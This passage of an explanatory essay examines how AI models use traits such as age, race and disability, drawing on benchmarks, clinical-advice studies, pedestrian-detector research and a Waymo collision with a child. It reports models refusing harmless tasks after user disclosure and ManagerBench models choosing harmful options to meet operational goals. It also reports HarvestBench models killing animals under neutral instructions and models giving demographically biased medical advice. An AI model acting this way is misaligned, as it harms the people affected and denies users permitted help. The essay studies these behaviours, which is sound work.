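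Later tests have supported the rankings more than the specific values assigned to lives. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The fitted scores correctly predicted an average of 94% of held-out choices, which included choices about saving people of different nationalities and religions. In another rerun on newer models, only Grok 4 Fast treated people roughly equally across race and sex.

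These studies focused on nationality, religion, race and sex. Age would be harder to interpret, because a model's preference for saving a 30-year-old over an older person might reflect the years each has left, which some philosophers recommend counting, rather than less weight given to people for being old.

### Trolley problems and kidneys

Trolley-style tests do vary age. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 10,000 dilemmas built from the nine factors of the Moral Machine survey. For each factor, it measures how much a change, such as from young to elderly, affects a character's chance of being spared. It then calculates the distance between a model's nine numbers and the human ones, and treats a short distance as good alignment.

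This measure rewards models for ranking lives by age. A model that matched people on the other eight factors but ignored age would be 0.49 away from the human result, which is the size of people's preference for the young. If the model also copied that preference, it would get a perfect score. A carmaker that used this score to choose its software would be selecting for a preference that German law forbids the car to act on.

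Other tests use traits that have no plausible bearing on survival. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) reports how often models decided for or against people in moral dilemmas that stated their race or religion. In dilemmas that didn't state the consequences, DeepSeek V3.2 decided against Hispanic people 25.6% of the time and in their favour 9.7% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 decided in favour of Muslims 15.2% of the time and against them 7.9% of the time. Gemma 2 9B, a small and older model, scored zero in both directions for every group. That could mean it treats the groups equally, but a model that gives the same answer whatever the dilemma says would also score zero.

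*KillBench*, a benchmark from the company White Circle, forced 15 models from nine providers to make life-or-death choices. It varied people's nationality, religion, body type and phones. Age was only a background detail, set at 20 or 50, so the results are better evidence about prejudice than about the disputed case of the young and the old.

Kidney allocation is closer to a decision that hospitals face. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared several models with human respondents and found that the models prioritized patients' attributes very differently from the humans. The models also rarely expressed indecision, naming one patient even when a coin toss was an option, although further training on a small number of examples often improved this. If a model always names one of two patients with equal claims, some detail has to tip the choice. If a hospital used the same model for every case,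 the same kind of patient could lose each time.

Little evidence supports putting such a model in charge yet. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Fair and Reliable Organ Allocation* (2025) states that it does not endorse using language models for real organ allocation.

### Same symptoms, different label

Clinical advice is a better place to look for both uses of a trait, because doctors ought to treat some patients differently. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 32 versions of each of 1,000 emergency-department cases, half real and half synthetic. The symptoms stayed the same while the patient's social or demographic label changed. The models produced more than 1.7 million answers about how urgent the case was, what tests to order, how to treat the patient and whether to assess their mental health.

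The labels greatly changed what the models recommended. Models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental-health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental-health assessments six or seven times as often as was clinically indicated. They recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients with high incomes, and often recommended only basic tests or none for those with lower incomes.

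Such a difference is justified only if the label still helps to predict harm once the doctor has read the rest of the chart. A patient's income doesn't change what a scan of her abdomen would show, so it isn't a medical reason to order or withhold one. Being gay is no reason to treat a patient's sprained ankle as a psychiatric problem. Homelessness is less clear, because a man with pneumonia and nowhere to rest may do badly if the hospital sends him away. Keeping him in for that reason adjusts his care, but sending him for an invasive procedure that others with his symptoms don't need exposes him to extra risk without benefit.

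Extra attention can therefore be an error as well as a benefit, and it can also be a way of allocating care. Calling a patient "urgent" is advice about that patient alone when the waiting room is empty, but when it's full, moving one person up the queue makes someone else wait. Omar and colleagues tested patients one at a time, so their results don't show how the models would choose between two patients who need the same doctor.

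The study's labels were mainly about race, income, housing, gender and sexuality. A similar test of age would need a different standard, because identical advice for every age would often be wrong. For example, a common score for estimating stroke risk in people with an irregular heartbeat gives one point for being 65 to 74 and two for being 75 or older. Recommending blood thinners equally often at 45 and 80 would go against good evidence. Testers would have to ask doctors in advance how much the advice should change with age, then look for models that change it too much, too little or in the wrong direction. Disability would need the same approach, because a spinal injury matters a great deal to advice about pressure sores but very little to advice about hay fever.

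Removing race from a system's inputs doesn't reliably prevent racial bias. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra help. The software didn't use race, but it predicted medical spending as a stand-in for illness, and less had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those flagged for help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

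### Does knowing the user make answers safer?

Someone who asks a chatbot how to fast for three days may be a healthy adult, a pregnant woman or a teenager with an eating disorder, and a safe answer for one could harm another. In 2025 Yuchen Wu and colleagues published PENGUIN, a benchmark of 14,000 such scenarios in seven sensitive areas of life. Each scenario has versions with and without details of the user's background, such as age, health and emotional state. Adding these details raised six models' safety scores by an average of 43.2%.

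This supports the case for adjusting care, but the size of the effect partly reflects the scoring. One criterion was how well the answer suited the particular user, and an answer written without any information about her is bound to score worse on that. The main comparison is also between a full profile and none, so the 43.2% can't be attributed to age or disability alone.

*Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare*, a smaller study from December 2025, examined advice on money and health from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the most vulnerable users, graders who didn't know the user's circumstances rated the answers 5 out of 7 for safety, while graders who did know them rated the same answers 3. The researchers rewrote the prompts to include the details that people said they would mention, but the answers didn't become significantly safer.

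The two studies are compatible. A complete profile may help a great deal even if the two or three facts that people volunteer do not. Disclosure can also make models less helpful, as in Yildirim's tests, where some models refused more harmless tasks after learning about the user. An assistant might do more good by asking one relevant question, such as whether the user takes any medicine, than by waiting for people to describe themselves. Wu and colleagues built a similar system, which asked an average of 2.7 questions and raised safety scores by up to 31.6%.

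### Children whom detectors miss

A car can't take extra care around a pedestrian it hasn't detected. *Bias Behind the Wheel*, a study by Xinyue Li, Zhenpeng Chen and colleagues first published in 2023 under another title, tested eight pedestrian detectors on more than 8,000 street images. The detectors' miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults, though nobody had built them to treat children differently. Children are smaller and take up fewer pixels, so a detector that applies one standard to everybody can leave them less protected.

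These were research detectors looking at single images. A driverless car also uses several cameras, often radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), and many frames in a row. These extra chances to detect people reduce the danger, but they may not reduce the inequality. For example, if a hypothetical detector missed 20% of adults and 40% of children in any one frame, and misses in successive frames were independent, it would miss about 3 in 10,000 adults and 102 in 10,000 children in all of five frames. A child would then be more than 30 times as likely to be missed as an adult, up from twice as likely in a single frame. Real frames resemble each other, however, so a child hidden by poor light in one may stay hidden in the next.

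There is much less evidence about wheelchair users, because ordinary driving datasets contain too few of them to support a good comparison. In 2021 computer-vision researchers created X-World, a simulated environment with pedestrians who use wheelchairs and canes, partly because no large standard benchmark included disabled people. The lack of data also makes it hard to say how unusual the failure in Moura's anecdote was.

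Engineers can correct this kind of gap without having the car estimate anyone's age. They can add more images of children and wheelchair users to the training data and report miss rates for each group separately. Separate reporting requires test images labeled by age and disability, so a company that deletes those labels to avoid discrimination can no longer check whether its cars miss children more often than adults.

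### The collision in Santa Monica

A Waymo taxi hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car detected her as soon as she began to come into view, so detection was not the obvious problem.

The fullest official account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents. At about 8:30 in the morning, the student, a nine-year-old girl, got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and crossed quickly between it and the SUV in front. The Waymo car was empty, having just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It had turned left and was travelling at 17 miles per hour, where the limit was 25. The girl fell when the car hit her, then walked to the kerb.

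A school zone with a 15 mph limit ended only about 40 feet before the crash site, a distance that takes 1.6 seconds at 17 mph. By Waymo's figures, the car slowed from 17 mph to under 6 before it hit her. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls in proportion to the distance it travels, and here the square fell by at least 17² − 6², or 253. Since 15² is 225, a car that first detected her at the same distance and braked equally hard from 15 mph would have stopped before reaching her.

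This rough calculation shows why Waymo's comparison with an attentive human driver leaves out an important question, which is how fast the car should have been going as it approached. Waymo put the human "in this same situation" and so took the approach speed for granted. NHTSA, by contrast, planned to examine how the system is meant to behave in and around school zones at drop-off times, and whether it kept to posted limits. The calculation doesn't show that the car broke the law or that a careful driver would have gone slower.

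Neither agency appears to have published a conclusion. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it released its preliminary report on 3 March 2026. It is also unclear from the public documents whether the software had classified the girl as a child, or would have driven differently if it had. The incident therefore isn't evidence of whether Waymo's cars use age to adjust care.

A second federal inquiry concerns school buses, another sign that children may be near. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026. A car that stops for a school bus protects nearby children without having to recognise them.

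### One trait, two tasks

Researchers could test whether a model keeps the two uses apart by giving it two tasks and changing only one trait, such as age. In the advice task, a user who is 30 or 80 asks whether it is safe to take a sleeping pill with a blood-pressure drug. In the allocation task, two patients, one 30 and the other 80, need the only ventilator. A model that keeps the uses apart will give the 80-year-old user more careful advice but won't prefer either patient because of age. A model that treats both users alike but picks the younger patient is using age to rank lives and not to adjust care.

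The advice task needs a control question whose answer shouldn't depend on the user's age, such as how to return a parcel. If the model's answers to that question also become slower, vaguer or more patronising when the user's age changes, the model is stereotyping rather than adjusting care.

The allocation task needs several versions, because a preference for the younger patient can have more than one cause.

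| What the prompt states | What a preference for the younger patient could mean |
|---|---|
| Ages only | The model assumes that the older patient is less likely to survive |
| Ages and equal chances of survival | The model counts remaining years, or favours youth |
| Ages, equal chances and equal remaining years | The model favours youth itself |

A preference that appears only in the first version may be compatible with triage by short-term survival, though not with the German Ethics Commission's rule for cars. If a preference disappears in the third version, that suggests the model is counting years of life. Researchers should also swap the order of the patients and run every version with and without the option of a coin toss, because a neutral option changed GPT-4o's answers so much.

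Researchers need about 780 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a model that picks the younger patient 55% of the time instead of 50%. The cases must differ from one another, because asking one question 780 times would measure only the model's response to that question.

No published study appears to have run both halves of this test on the same models. The closest, *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas* (Xu, Zhu and Yan, 2026), put nine models through 50,400 trials in four dilemmas, some about protecting people and some about harming them. Open-source models showed stronger preferences for marginalised groups, while closed models tended to favour mainstream groups. The models' choices followed consistent patterns in the protective dilemmas and varied more in the harmful ones, which suggests that the framing changes how traits affect a decision. But both kinds of dilemma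 make the model favour one person over another, so they don't test adjustments of care that take nothing from anyone, such as warning an 80-year-old about a sleeping pill.

*Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) simulates a hospital that is running out of beds, where separate AI agents assess patients, allocate the beds and audit the decisions. It uses pairs of patients who differ only in one trait. This design could help locate bias. For example, if the assessing agent gives the older patient in a pair a lower chance of survival, age has entered through p. If the two assessments match and the allocating agent still picks the younger patient, age has entered through w.

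### From answers to actions

Even well-designed questions about dilemmas measure only a model's answers, and most systems that affect people do more than answer such questions. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the preferences they had measured affected models' other work. They asked models to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and told them that if their entry won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The model had ranked some of these outcomes highly, such as saving people of a nationality it favoured, and others low. Other AI models then judged the entries without knowing whether each was tied to a high-ranked or low-ranked outcome.

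| What differed between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome, against a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a strong effort, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The others show that the models could do better or worse work and that the judges could tell the difference. So a model that consistently prefers Japanese lives in A-or-B questions doesn't seem to try harder to save them.

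Zhou and Ackerman's result is reassuring about hidden motives but less so about triage. A hospital that asked a model to choose between two patients would be asking almost the same kind of question as the experiment did, so the preference measured there could directly determine the model's choice. The result is therefore better evidence about a model that writes discharge letters than about one that ranks a waiting list.

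A model's behaviour can also be worse than its stated values. *ManagerBench* (2025) found that models' ratings of how harmful various actions were resembled people's, yet many of the models consistently chose the harmful option when it helped to meet an operational goal. A model might likewise rate old patients as equally important and still pass over them if its task is to shorten hospital stays.

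*Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) compares how a model responds when it gets all the facts at once and when some arrive after it has already recommended a patient. A doctor who talks a case through with an assistant may therefore get a different allocation from the one recorded in a benchmark.

Instructions may matter most. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) had nine models manage tractors bringing in a corn harvest. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it or use extra fuel to steer around it. Five of the six reasoning models killed fewer than 6% of the animals when given a briefing about morality, but all six killed more than 84% when given a neutral one. The models reliably avoided rocks, so they were able to steer around obstacles.

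The experiment concerned animals in a corn field, and models may well protect people without a reminder. But it measures what models do when protection requires giving something up, and it shows how much one paragraph of instructions can change their actions. A hospital that wants to know whether its assistant ranks patients by age should therefore test it under the instructions, targets and shortages it will have on the ward.
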